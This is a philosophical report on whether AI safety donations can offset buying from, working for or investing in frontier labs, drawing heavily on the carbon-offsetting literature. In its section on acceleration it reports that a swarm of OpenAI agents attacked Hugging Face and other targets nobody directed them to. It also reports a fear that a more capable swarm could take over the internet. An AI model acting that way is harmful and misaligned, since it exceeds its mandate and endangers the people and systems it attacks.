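# Can donations to AI safety offset a contribution to faster AI development?

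## What does it mean to offset a contribution to AI acceleration?

Moral offsetting is the practice of doing something good to make up for a harm one has done or is about to do. The best-known similar practice is carbon offsetting, in which a traveller takes a flight and pays someone to plant trees. Some people who fear advanced AI apply the same idea when they buy products from the companies that build it, work for those companies or own part of them. They believe their support makes a disaster slightly more likely, so they give money to AI safety to make up for it.

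The examples in this section are three invented people who worry about the technology they are helping to advance. The subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot and gives another $20 a month to an AI safety charity. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* lists $20 as the monthly price of Anthropic's Pro plan. The engineer trains new models at the company that makes such a chatbot and donates a tenth of a large salary. The investor bought shares in the company when it was small and donates part of the gain now that their value has multiplied.

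### Labs, acceleration and risk

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Capabilities are what a model can do, from writing software to carrying out a long task without help. Acceleration means making AI systems reach a given level of capability sooner than they otherwise would. If labs would have reached some level in June 2030, and extra investment lets them reach it in May 2030, the investment has accelerated AI by a month.

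Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and to keep doing so once it can get around their checks. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a misaligned system, or people misusing a capable one, will harm whole societies or even cause human extinction. The case against acceleration is that capabilities may arrive before alignment research and regulation are ready for them. A safety donation funds technical research, policy work or advocacy meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

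The three contributors can each point to an expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, but not to a victim. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's help to a lab raises the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in a billion. The expected harm is then a thousandth of a death. If *h* is the expected harm a contributor adds and *b* is the expected harm the donation averts, the donation is large enough to leave the world no worse when *b* ≥ *h*.

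### Bad and wrong

That inequality concerns whether an outcome is bad, whereas offsetting concerns whether an action is wrong. An earthquake is bad even though nobody has acted wrongly, and a drunk driver acts wrongly even if he gets home without hitting anyone. An act is permissible if it is not wrong, so a permissible act need not be admirable or the best thing one could have done.

There is also a middle category of acts that philosophers call *pro tanto* wrong, which means they have a feature that makes them wrong unless other reasons outweigh it. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend is *pro tanto* wrong, but it is permissible if you do it to drive an injured stranger to hospital.

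Someone who pushes a stranger into a canal and then saves a different stranger from drowning has not changed the number of people who drown, but it would be odd to conclude that he did nothing wrong. So showing that *b* ≥ *h* is not enough to show that a contributor did nothing wrong.

### The definition

This report uses the definition of offsetting that the philosophers John, Askell and Wilkinson give in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (2024). Suppose someone acts in a way that will do harm unless something further happens, when they had a permissible and less harmful alternative. They offset that act if they perform a separate act, at least as beneficial as the first is harmful, with the intention of making the first permissible. The subscriber fits this definition because she could have done without the chatbot, her gift is a separate payment, she believes it does at least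 as much good as the subscription does harm, and she gives it so that she may keep subscribing. The definition doesn't guarantee that her gift makes the subscription permissible, only that she intends it to.

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting* (2019), works out what success would be. Call the bad act B and the good act G. There are two things about B that G might cancel, and each gives a thesis:

- **The Wrongness Offsetting Thesis.** It is possible for B to be wrong on its own and yet for doing both B and G to be permissible.
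- **The Blameworthiness Offsetting Thesis.** It is possible for B on its own to make you a morally worse person than you would be if you did neither act, and yet for doing both to leave you no worse.

These formulas also cover cases that aren't offsetting, so Foerster adds conditions. Dropping a child off at soccer practice and never coming back would be wrong, and picking her up later makes it fine, but nobody would call picking her up an offset. He therefore requires that B still harm someone even when G accompanies it. He also requires that the agent could have done G without B, and that the agent does G to offset B.

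The two definitions differ on whether some harm must remain for an action to count as an offset. In a later blog post, Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), Foerster argued that a carbon offset that fully cancels a flight's emissions is not a moral offset, because it prevents the flight from harming anyone, much as repairing faulty brakes makes a car safe to drive. John and colleagues count preventing harm as one of several kinds of offset. Their broader definition is more convenient for AI, because it is unclear whether a safety donation undoes the danger a contributor has added or does some good elsewhere.

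According to Foerster, whether wrongness offsetting is possible depends on which moral theory is true. Under maximising consequentialism, an act is permissible only if the agent had no better option. The subscriber could cancel the chatbot and still send $20 to the charity. Under possibilism, what matters is what she *could* do, so if the subscription does more harm than good, it stays wrong however much she gives. Under actualism, what matters is what she *would* do, and if she would keep the money once she had nothing to feel guilty about, the alternative to paying and giving is doing neither, so the offset can work. Some philosophers consider this leniency a reason to reject actualism. John and colleagues add that it helps only people who are nearly certain they would not otherwise give and who cannot simply donate now. Offsetting is even less promising under Kant's ethics, because if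 an act treats someone merely as a means, a kindness elsewhere does not change how that act treated them.

Foerster thinks the thesis about blame is true even if the thesis about wrongness is false, but whether a gift offsets blame depends on the giver's motive. On a leading account of moral worth, people deserve praise for a good act to the extent that what moves them is also what makes the act good. On this account, an engineer who gives only to keep his own moral record clean deserves no praise, so his gift offsets none of the blame. An engineer who gives so that the world is not worse for his work deserves some praise, because that motive plausibly involves concern for the people in it. A large enough gift could leave him no worse a person than if he had neither taken the job nor given anything. He could still be acting wrongly every day he goes to work, because whether a contributor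 may continue depends on the thesis about wrongness.

### What offsetting is not

Compensation, in the ordinary sense, goes to the victim and takes the wrong for granted. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg owes her the hospital bill, and paying it does not mean that he was entitled to hit her. John and colleagues describe this as the usual view among writers on criminal justice: making the victim whole does not erase the wrong, but failing to do so may be a further one. Offsetters hope for more than this. They want there to be no wrong left over. (A payment to the victim can be an attempted offset too, if the payer makes it with that hope.)

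Choosing the lesser evil also differs from offsetting. In one of Foerster's cases, a man blocks the path to five people in danger, and the only way past him is to step on his foot. Doing so is permissible, but rescuing the five does not offset the injury, because the rescue was impossible without it. The subscriber's case is different, since she can give without subscribing. The engineer's is less clear. If he could never have given so much without the lab's salary, his job starts to resemble the step on the foot, and John and colleagues doubt that a donation is a genuine offset when the harmful act itself supplies the means to make it.

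Most giving by people with ties to AI companies may not be offsetting. A founder who gives because the money can do good is not offsetting anything, however large the gift. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven cofounders had pledged 80% of their wealth, and that other employees had committed shares, which the company says it will match. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Neither outlet calls the gifts offsets. It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. A forum post, *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* (2026), repeats hearsay that many employees of AI companies give mainly to other causes.

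A pledge can also have a purpose close to offsetting without being an offset. Jay Bailey, who was applying for a safety job at a frontier lab, promised to donate everything he would earn there beyond what a less lucrative job would pay. He wanted to keep the money from biasing his judgement. He reported that the job became less attractive almost at once, although he had thought he was indifferent to the pay. Other people give because they do not expect to do everything they morally should. Foerster calls this moral triaging, which means starting with whatever does the most moral good for the least effort. A subscriber who says "I ought to cancel, I know I won't, so I will at least donate" is triaging. She concedes that the subscription is wrong, which an offsetter hopes to avoid.

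### A donation offset for ChatGPT

In March 2023, Jeffrey Ladish wrote in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* that he expected to spend $480 on OpenAI's chatbot over two years and would donate the same amount. He split the donation equally between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning about extinction from AI, and GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance.

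Ladish thought OpenAI was scaling up its models recklessly. He also found the models very useful, and thought it would be bad for the world if conscientious people gave them up, since those people would then be at a disadvantage in fields such as alignment and AI policy. The $20 a month he paid OpenAI was little to a company spending hundreds of millions on training, "but it is something", and he wanted to acknowledge it. He argued that offsetting a harm is better than contributing to it and doing nothing, and that offsets train people to notice the harms they contribute to.

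Ladish considered an objection common in effective altruism, the movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. According to this objection, you should spend your whole budget for doing good on the best cause you can find, and you have no reason to favour a problem because you made it worse. Ladish called this a decent point. He replied that a public and costly commitment shows other people that you care about a shared problem, which makes it easier to act on it together. That is a good reason to announce the donation, but it has little to do with whether the donation makes the subscription permissible.

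He said he chose the recipients quickly. He credited MIRI with a solid record of drawing attention to the risk and pressing labs to be less reckless, and he hoped that GovAI's work on regulation would buy time. When a reader asked why he matched his spending one to one, he said he had no principled reason. He thought the ratio was an obvious one that people might settle on, and he doubted that rough estimates of the harm would produce a better one.

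Ladish's practice barely counts as an offset under the strict definition. He did not advise worried people to stop paying for these tools, even if they never donated, and he said he would not think less of anyone who didn't donate. He seems to have regarded the subscription as harmful but not wrong. His practice better fits the looser definition in the EA Forum's *Moral offsetting*, which describes undoing wrongs in one area by donating to charities that work there and does not mention making an act permissible.

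### What has to be true

A donation can make a wrongful contribution permissible only if five separate claims are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

1. **The contribution is wrong without the donation.** If paying for a chatbot was permissible all along, there is nothing to cancel, and the gift is simply a good deed.
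2. **Offsets can cancel wrongs.** This is Foerster's first thesis. Barry and Cullity (2021), who ask whether pairing an act that raises a risk with one that lowers it by as much can make the whole permissible, say that the answer is apparently sometimes yes and sometimes no. A contributor needs AI acceleration to be on the right side of that line.
3. **The donation is the right kind of good act.** Foerster mentions two conditions that one might impose here. The good act may have to concern the same subject as the harm, which would rule out malaria nets as an offset for work at a frontier lab. It may also have to go beyond the call of duty, and then an investor who already owed a tenth of her wealth to good causes could not count that tenth.
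4. **The donation is large enough.** The natural minimum is *b* ≥ *h*. But if the reason not to cause harm is stronger than the reason to prevent it, equal amounts will not do, and Foerster allows that the reason for the good act might have to be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one.
5. **The donation delivers.** The money has to pay for work that would not have happened anyway, and the work has to make AI safer. Staff at MIRI had told Ladish that the institute could use more money but was not badly short of it; he had not asked GovAI.

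## Is there a wrong to offset in the first place?

The subscriber, the engineer and the investor need an offset only if their contributions are wrong without one. The argument that they are wrong has four premises:

1. The contribution brings dangerous AI capabilities forward.
2. Bringing them forward raises the expected harm.
3. Raising the expected harm wrongs the people exposed to it, because they have not agreed to the risk.
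4. The benefits do not justify doing so.

Each premise has serious critics, and what is left for a donation to do depends on which premise fails.

### Would someone else have done it?

If the engineer turns down his job, the lab will probably hire the next candidate on its list. His counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if he takes the job and what happens if he doesn't, is then much smaller than his work there would suggest. This is called the argument from replaceability. But his impact also depends on where the candidate he displaces goes. If she joins a rival lab, the industry gains an engineer, but if she joins a bank, it gains only the difference between his skill and hers.

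The subscriber is harder to replace. A chatbot has no fixed number of subscribers, so when she cancels, nobody takes her place. The lab loses $20 a month, less what it spent on running the model for her, though a lab that is short of chips could sell the spare capacity to another customer. Her best defence for subscribing is that the sum is tiny.

It matters when the investor bought his shares and from whom. If he bought them from another shareholder, the lab received nothing, though his demand may have raised the price at which it could sell new shares. If he bought them in a funding round, the lab got his money, but a popular round would have filled without him. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports a $20 billion round at the AI company xAI. A $10,000 stake would be one two-millionth of that. The investor in the example bought when his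 company was small and perhaps short of backers, so the argument that others would have invested in his place is weaker for him. That argument has also been used to defend Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety and invested in Anthropic.

Even a whole lab's delay may postpone dangerous AI capabilities by less than one would expect. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. If the effect is proportional, an engineer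 whose work starts such a run a day early brings those capabilities forward by one to two hours.

Some people claim that nobody's choices make much difference. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Drago rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still influence which technologies come first. Acceleration is also about when a system is built, which may depend on people's choices even if somebody is certain to build it.

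A small contribution may also have a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a lab buys computing power in blocks of $1 million, and buys another block whenever its subscription income has grown by that much. Most $20 payments change nothing, but one in 50,000 triggers a purchase. If a subscriber doesn't know how close the lab is to its next purchase, her payment has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing $1 million of spending, which is $20 in expectation. This reasoning is weaker if the lab can raise billions from investors and doesn't tie its spending closely to subscriptions.

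Other replies hold that a contribution can be wrong even if it makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds imperceptibly to the pain of a thousand victims. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. One could then assign each contributor a share of the harm. If a million subscribers pay for training that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, each subscriber's share is a one-in-a-billion chance, even if the lab would have trained the model without that subscriber's money.

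A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the robbers had another driver waiting. Christopher Kutz, another philosopher, bases complicity on intentionally taking part in what a group does. Complicity fits the engineer best, because making models more capable is his job. The investor wants the lab to succeed but doesn't build anything. The subscriber wants help with her emails, and buying a product doesn't usually mean taking part in the manufacturer's plans.

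If only counterfactual impact matters, a fully replaceable contributor adds no expected harm, so *h* is zero and he has nothing to offset. If he is responsible for a share of the total harm, his donation has to match that share, even though the harm would have happened without him. If the wrong is complicity, it isn't obvious how large a donation would offset it. A getaway driver can't make up for his part in a robbery by paying for extra police patrols, and an engineer who thinks he is complicit should doubt that any donation would make up for his part in speeding up AI development.

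### Does sooner mean worse?

The main case against acceleration is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now argues that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI systems have become good enough at building their successors that progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

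Governments need time as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This makes it harder to say how much harm one contributor's hour or two does. Losing an hour from a two-year gap adds some risk if the risk falls steadily as researchers work, but it may change very little if safety depends on a breakthrough that is ten years away.

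The case on the other side starts from the people who die while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

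(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%.

"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40 in his example) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). It follows from these assumptions that waiting a little longer adds to the life expectancy of people now alive as long as *x* is falling each year by more than

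*m*₀(1 − *x*) − *m*₁.

At a risk of 20%, the threshold is about 1.9 percentage points a year. At 50%, it is about 1.2, because people lose less from a delay when the launch would probably have killed everyone anyway. For most starting risks and rates of safety progress that Bostrom tries, the best delay is less than ten years.

However, the constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. One person in 40 would be about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With that figure, the threshold at a 20% risk drops to about half a percentage point a year. A two-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one percentage point, much less than Amodei hopes for.

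Bostrom and Amodei also agree that the value of a month's delay depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers get the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to speed up at first and pause briefly before deployment. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If they are right, a contributor who shortened the early years of AI development may have done little harm, or even some good, but shortening the final stretch does much more harm. Amodei's essay suggests that the final stretch has begun. The contributor also can't guarantee that anyone will pause before deployment.

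Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for acceleration more directly. He thinks it will bring billions of living people faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. To those who ask about the next billion years, he replies that in almost every other area people accept that such distant consequences are too hard to predict.

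This argument and Bostrom's calculations leave out most of what worries the people who want delay. Extinction would also prevent every future generation. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* summarises their reasoning that protecting those generations is so valuable that what people now alive would lose from delay is negligible by comparison. The post also disputes the analogy with other extinction risks, such as an asteroid. An asteroid could leave an empty planet, whereas an AI takeover would leave AIs, whose lives might or might not have value. Bostrom counts only existing people, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that finding the best timeline all things considered would mean weighing other important factors too. A critic in a forum discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote it as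 support for acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

If acceleration is good on balance, the subscriber's $20 a month needs no offset, and a gift to a campaign for a pause would do harm. Many contributors won't know whether their contribution helps or harms, which is called sign uncertainty. They might donate as insurance, but the choice of charity then matters, because research that makes AI systems safer is useful whether or not acceleration is harmful, while slowing AI down is useful only if acceleration is harmful.

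### Money for the most careful lab

Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still believe that a particular lab lowers the risk. Amodei (2026) makes this claim for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a company that builds AI carefully can leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist. It can publish safety techniques for competitors to adopt, and its good practices put pressure on them, which he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

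Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

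Anthropic has also begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

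Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic was never founded. Still, the argument is stronger for some contributors than for others. A subscriber who switches to Anthropic from a more reckless lab takes money away from that lab without adding much to the industry's total revenue, whereas a first-time customer does add to it. Similarly, an engineer who joins from a rival lab adds less to the industry's workforce than one who joins from a bank.

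Even if the engineer thinks the lab probably helps, he may still have something to offset. Suppose he is 75% sure that his work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, but thinks there is a 25% chance that it raises the risk by five in a million. On average, his work raises the risk by 0.5 in a million. He would have nothing to offset if he thought his work lowered the risk on average.

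### Who agreed to the risk?

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported. One objection to such a gamble is that it may turn out badly, and another is that the people at risk never agreed to it. Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas almost none of the eight billion people exposed to the risks of AI development have consented to them.

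A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be far too strict, because nobody could drive a car. In the example from the previous section, a contributor adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Averaged over the world's population, each person's added chance of death is about one in eight trillion, which is surely less than the danger a motorist poses to a pedestrian he passes. Someone who objects to the contributor's risk has to appeal to something other than its size, such as her share in a project whose total risk is large.

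Driving also differs from AI development in how societies control it. Most people benefit from roads, and elected governments set speed limits and require insurance. On one common view, this makes the risk fair even though no pedestrian has consented to the risk from any particular car. Laws on frontier AI could do something similar, and Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. A contributor to a lab that follows rules the public has chosen would have a better answer to the complaint about consent than one whose lab sets its own limits. But if one country makes the rules, people elsewhere have no say in them, even though they share the risk of a global catastrophe.

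Perhaps people would agree if someone asked them. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient on that basis, when surgery gives him the best prospects given the risks he faces beforehand. Bostrom's figures suggest that many people's prospects would improve. But he also finds that their interests conflict, because people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. People also care about more than their own interests. A woman of 80 might rather die at 85 than gamble with her grandchildren's lives. And unlike the unconscious patient, most of these people can be asked whether they agree.

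Delaying AI development, like speeding it up, imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. Those who think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one will treat the two differently.

If people have no claim against such small risks, acceleration may make the world worse without wronging anyone in particular. Offsetting is most promising in this case, because only the expected harm needs repair, and a donation with *b* ≥ *h* repairs it. If the wrong is exposing people to risk without their agreement, the contributor has more than the expected harm to answer for, because the donation doesn't obtain that agreement.

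### Can the benefits justify it?

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Benefits this large seem to justify some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a few percent chance of disaster.

But a contributor can't claim the benefits of AI as a whole, because most of them would arrive without her, as would the dangers. She can claim only the value of getting those benefits slightly sooner, plus whatever she gains herself. Neither help with emails nor a large salary justifies putting strangers in danger. The justification has to be saving people who would otherwise have died before a cure arrived.

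Many moral theories also limit which harms benefits can justify. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, even though more people would survive. A risk to everyone is easier to defend because the people exposed to it also stand to gain, but they don't all stand to gain equally. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting a few years for the cures, so the extra risk may not be worth it for her. Benefits to other people, such as a dying man who can't wait, would then have to justify the risk to her.

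If they do justify it, contributing is *pro tanto* wrong but permissible, like breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help an injured stranger, and needs no offset. The friend may still deserve an apology. Similarly, a contributor could give to AI safety because she has put people in danger and owes them some effort to make them safer.

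## Do carbon offsets cancel the harm of emissions?

Someone who can't justify contributing to faster AI development by its benefits may hope that a donation will cancel the wrong. Philosophers have studied this idea most closely for greenhouse gas emissions, where each person also adds a little to a danger that millions of people create together.

### The case for yes

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argued that justice forbids us to harm others with our emissions, and that offsetting is a cheap way to comply. If you pay someone to take a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air for every tonne you emit, he argued, your emissions do no harm and nobody has a complaint against you. The offset removes different molecules from the ones you added, but that makes no difference to warming. William MacAskill made the same argument in *Doing Good Better* (2015).

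This would explain why carbon offsets seem more respectable than Cheatneutral, a parody website that offered to offset infidelity by paying someone else to stay faithful. That payment does nothing for the betrayed partner, whereas a carbon offset, if Broome is right, leaves no comparable victim.

According to Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, offsetting the roughly 1,200 tonnes an average American emits over a lifetime would cost $6,000, or 20 cents a day, at MacAskill's figure of $5 a tonne. Most serious providers charge about three times as much, but even that is a small burden compared with giving up flying, driving and meat.

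In *The Morality of Carbon Offsets for Luxury Emissions*, Broadhead and Placani (2021) defend offsets for emissions that serve no vital need, such as those from a passenger's third holiday flight in three months. They argue that if the offset removes as much gas as the flight adds, total emissions are the same as if the passenger had not flown, so the passenger has met the duty to do no harm. They accept that staying at home would be better but deny that this makes the flight impermissible. They also adopt Foerster's conditions for moral offsetting, one of which is that some harm remains. If their argument works, the flight fails that condition because it harms nobody through the climate.

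### Four things to do about a dropped brick

Whether an offset can make an act permissible may depend on whom it helps, and how. John and colleagues imagine a case to distinguish the possibilities, in which Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot.

| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | Catches the brick before it lands | Gemma, who escapes injury |
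| Compensatory | Lets it break a bone in her foot, then pays her hospital bills and helps around the house | Gemma, who still has a broken foot |
| Non-compensatory, on-target | Lets it break the bone, then gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Other people, who avoid a similar injury |
| Non-compensatory, off-target | Lets it break the bone, then gives to UNICEF | Other people, who get a different kind of help |

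If Hiroki catches the brick, as he was certain he would, Gemma has little to complain about. If it injures her, he has wronged her even if he pays her bills, and giving to a charity instead wouldn't make it up to her. The philosopher Victor Tadros describes an exception. Suppose Hiroki has injured Gemma, a second man has injured Omar, and each man is better placed to help the other's victim. The two men may then have to swap duties, but Gemma still gets her compensation, and injuring her was still wrong.

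John and colleagues know of no practice ordinarily called offsetting that tries to make up for one kind of harm by doing a different kind of good. People who feel guilty about eating meat, for example, give to help farm animals rather than libraries. Yet it is hard to see why the kind of good should matter, since saving a bricklayer's foot does no more for Gemma than vaccinating a child. The best explanation John and colleagues find is that people who cause a kind of harm ought to show that they oppose it, which encourages others to take it seriously. That is a reason to help bricklayers rather than vaccinate children, but it doesn't make dropping the brick permissible.

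Broome and MacAskill treat a carbon offset like catching the brick. John and colleagues think it is more like giving to the bricklayers' charity, and they compare two people:

- Nikita flies from London to Thailand on holiday and pays for trees that will absorb at least as much greenhouse gas as her flight emits. In expectation, the flight alone would cause roughly a thousandth of a death, about as much as the help to a lab in the first section's example.
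- Marvin enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least as many deaths.

Marvin's donation plainly doesn't make the arson permissible. Nikita's offset seems different because it appears to leave no victims, but John and colleagues argue that it does leave some.

### Different storms, different victims

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means small differences grow into large ones. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, wrote that small errors in the broad pattern of the weather tend to double in about three days. At that rate, a difference grows a thousandfold in a month. According to John and colleagues, a butterfly is too weak to change the weather this way, but moving several kilograms of carbon dioxide from one place to another is enough.

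If a plane emits carbon dioxide over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin absorb the same amount in June, each event sets off its own chain of changes, and the second does not reverse the first. Decades later, storms and droughts strike at different times and places than they would have without either event. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) gives an invented example. If you stay at home, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057. If you fly, Sumaiya escapes, but tornadoes hit Jessica in 2027 and Alex in 2087. If you fly and buy an offset, only Jessica is hit. The offset brings the number of tornadoes back down to one, but that one hits Jessica, who would have been safe if you had stayed at home.

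Buying offsets in advance doesn't solve the problem. Stefánsson imagines a baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions and goes for a Sunday drive twenty years later. The drive can still cause a storm, which may harm people other than those the offset protected. A filter that stops the gas from leaving a factory chimney is an exception. Stefánsson's own exception is paying a neighbour to stay at home while you drive, when the neighbour was about to drive the same route at the same speed in a similar car. Ordinary travellers rarely have such an opportunity.

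John and colleagues argue that someone can harm Jessica even by such a roundabout route. They imagine a machine whose workings nobody can follow. Pressing its button causes a randomly chosen person in a nearby town to die painfully. Whoever presses the button harms that person, however obscure the mechanism. And if obscure mechanisms didn't count, emissions would never harm anyone, so there would be nothing to offset.

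Elson sees a dilemma here for people who defend offsets. If only the total amount of gas in the atmosphere mattered, offsets would work, but it would be hard to say whom one person's emissions harmed. If the atmosphere is chaotic, one flight can do real harm, but the offset doesn't undo it. Broome himself later stressed the chaos, writing in 2019 that a Sunday drive would completely change who is exposed to cholera and other deadly risks in fifty years' time. Baras notes in *Carbon Offsetting* that Broome cited no research for this claim, and Baras knows of none. John and colleagues do cite atmospheric physics research that supports it, though nobody can check what any particular flight did.

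The chaos argument may prove too much, since someone who emitted nothing and spent her life removing carbon from the air would also redirect storms. Baras concludes that shifting harm can't be a reason to prefer staying at home, because staying at home shifts harm too. Marvin, by contrast, could have left the family alone.

Stefánsson considers a similar objection, that going for a walk could affect distant storms. He replies that some theoretical models predict this effect, whereas the danger from emissions is well established. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, answer that this difference in confidence doesn't matter. If you shake the bag before a lottery draw that will pick one of a hundred people to suffer some harm, you can be 99% sure that you have changed the victim, but you haven't put anyone in greater danger.

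### Each person's risk

That lottery suggests another defence of offsetting. Perhaps Nikita's duty to other people is to avoid worsening anyone's prospects, judged *ex ante*, by the risks each person faces beforehand rather than by who suffers in the end. When she books her flight, she can't know whom it will hurt or whom the trees will save. As far as she can tell, the flight slightly raises everyone's chance of disaster and the trees lower it by the same amount. John and colleagues call this *ex ante* harm prevention and accept that most carbon offsetting would count as an example.

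Barry and Cullity compare carbon offsetting to boating on a polluted river. Meg's motorboat leaks a toxin into water that people downstream drink, but while she is out she runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as she adds. Peg rows and leaks nothing, though her oars stir the toxin already there. Both women may change who falls ill, but neither increases anyone's risk. Greg takes a motorboat out on the same river but runs his extractor on a different one. He puts one town in more danger and another in less, and he can't easily justify the first by pointing to the second. Barry and Cullity say offsetting can be like Meg's boating, but only if it removes gas from the air (sequestering) rather than paying someone else not to emit it (forestalling).

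Stefánsson thinks people who offset are like Greg, because the harm from a flight tends to come earlier than the benefit from the trees, and to different people. Barry and Cullity concede that there is usually a delay, but calculate that it matters little. Broome estimated that a lifetime of emissions without offsets shortens other people's lives by about six months in total, assuming the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If every offset takes effect a year late, only a thousandth of that harm remains, or about four hours. Barry and Cullity estimate that fifty years of driving takes about 80 hours of life from American pedestrians under 20, which people accept for convenience.

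In a later exchange, Stefánsson and a co-author replaced the single bag with two. Each bag holds a ball for every person in the world and some blanks. Anyone picked from the first bag is harmed, and anyone picked from the second benefits. Stefánsson and his co-author say there is a strong moral reason not to draw from both, since the person harmed will almost certainly not be the one who benefits. Elson disagrees, because he thinks everyone could reasonably accept the two draws when everyone has a ball in both bags and nobody's overall risk goes up.

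This disagreement depends on whether the harms that would occur if you stayed at home have a special status. Someone who pulls a cat's tail disturbs a cat that was entitled to be left alone. Elson denies that there is any comparable arrangement of future storms for a traveller to disturb. Mintz-Woo, in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, replies that there is a defensible default, which could justify not flying even if you planned to offset the flight. If he is right, Jessica can complain that you moved a tornado onto her when you could have left things as they were, whereas on Elson's view she was only unlucky.

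### The mercenary

John and colleagues reject the *ex ante* defence because of what it seems to permit. In their example, a mercenary named Carolina, sent by a repressive government to kill civilians, finds a crowd sheltering beside a wall. She fires several rounds almost straight up so that they will fall on the crowd about 30 seconds later and kill several people. Then she has a change of heart and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she can't tell who. As far as she knows, the vest lowers each civilian's risk of injury and death by as much as her bullets raised it.

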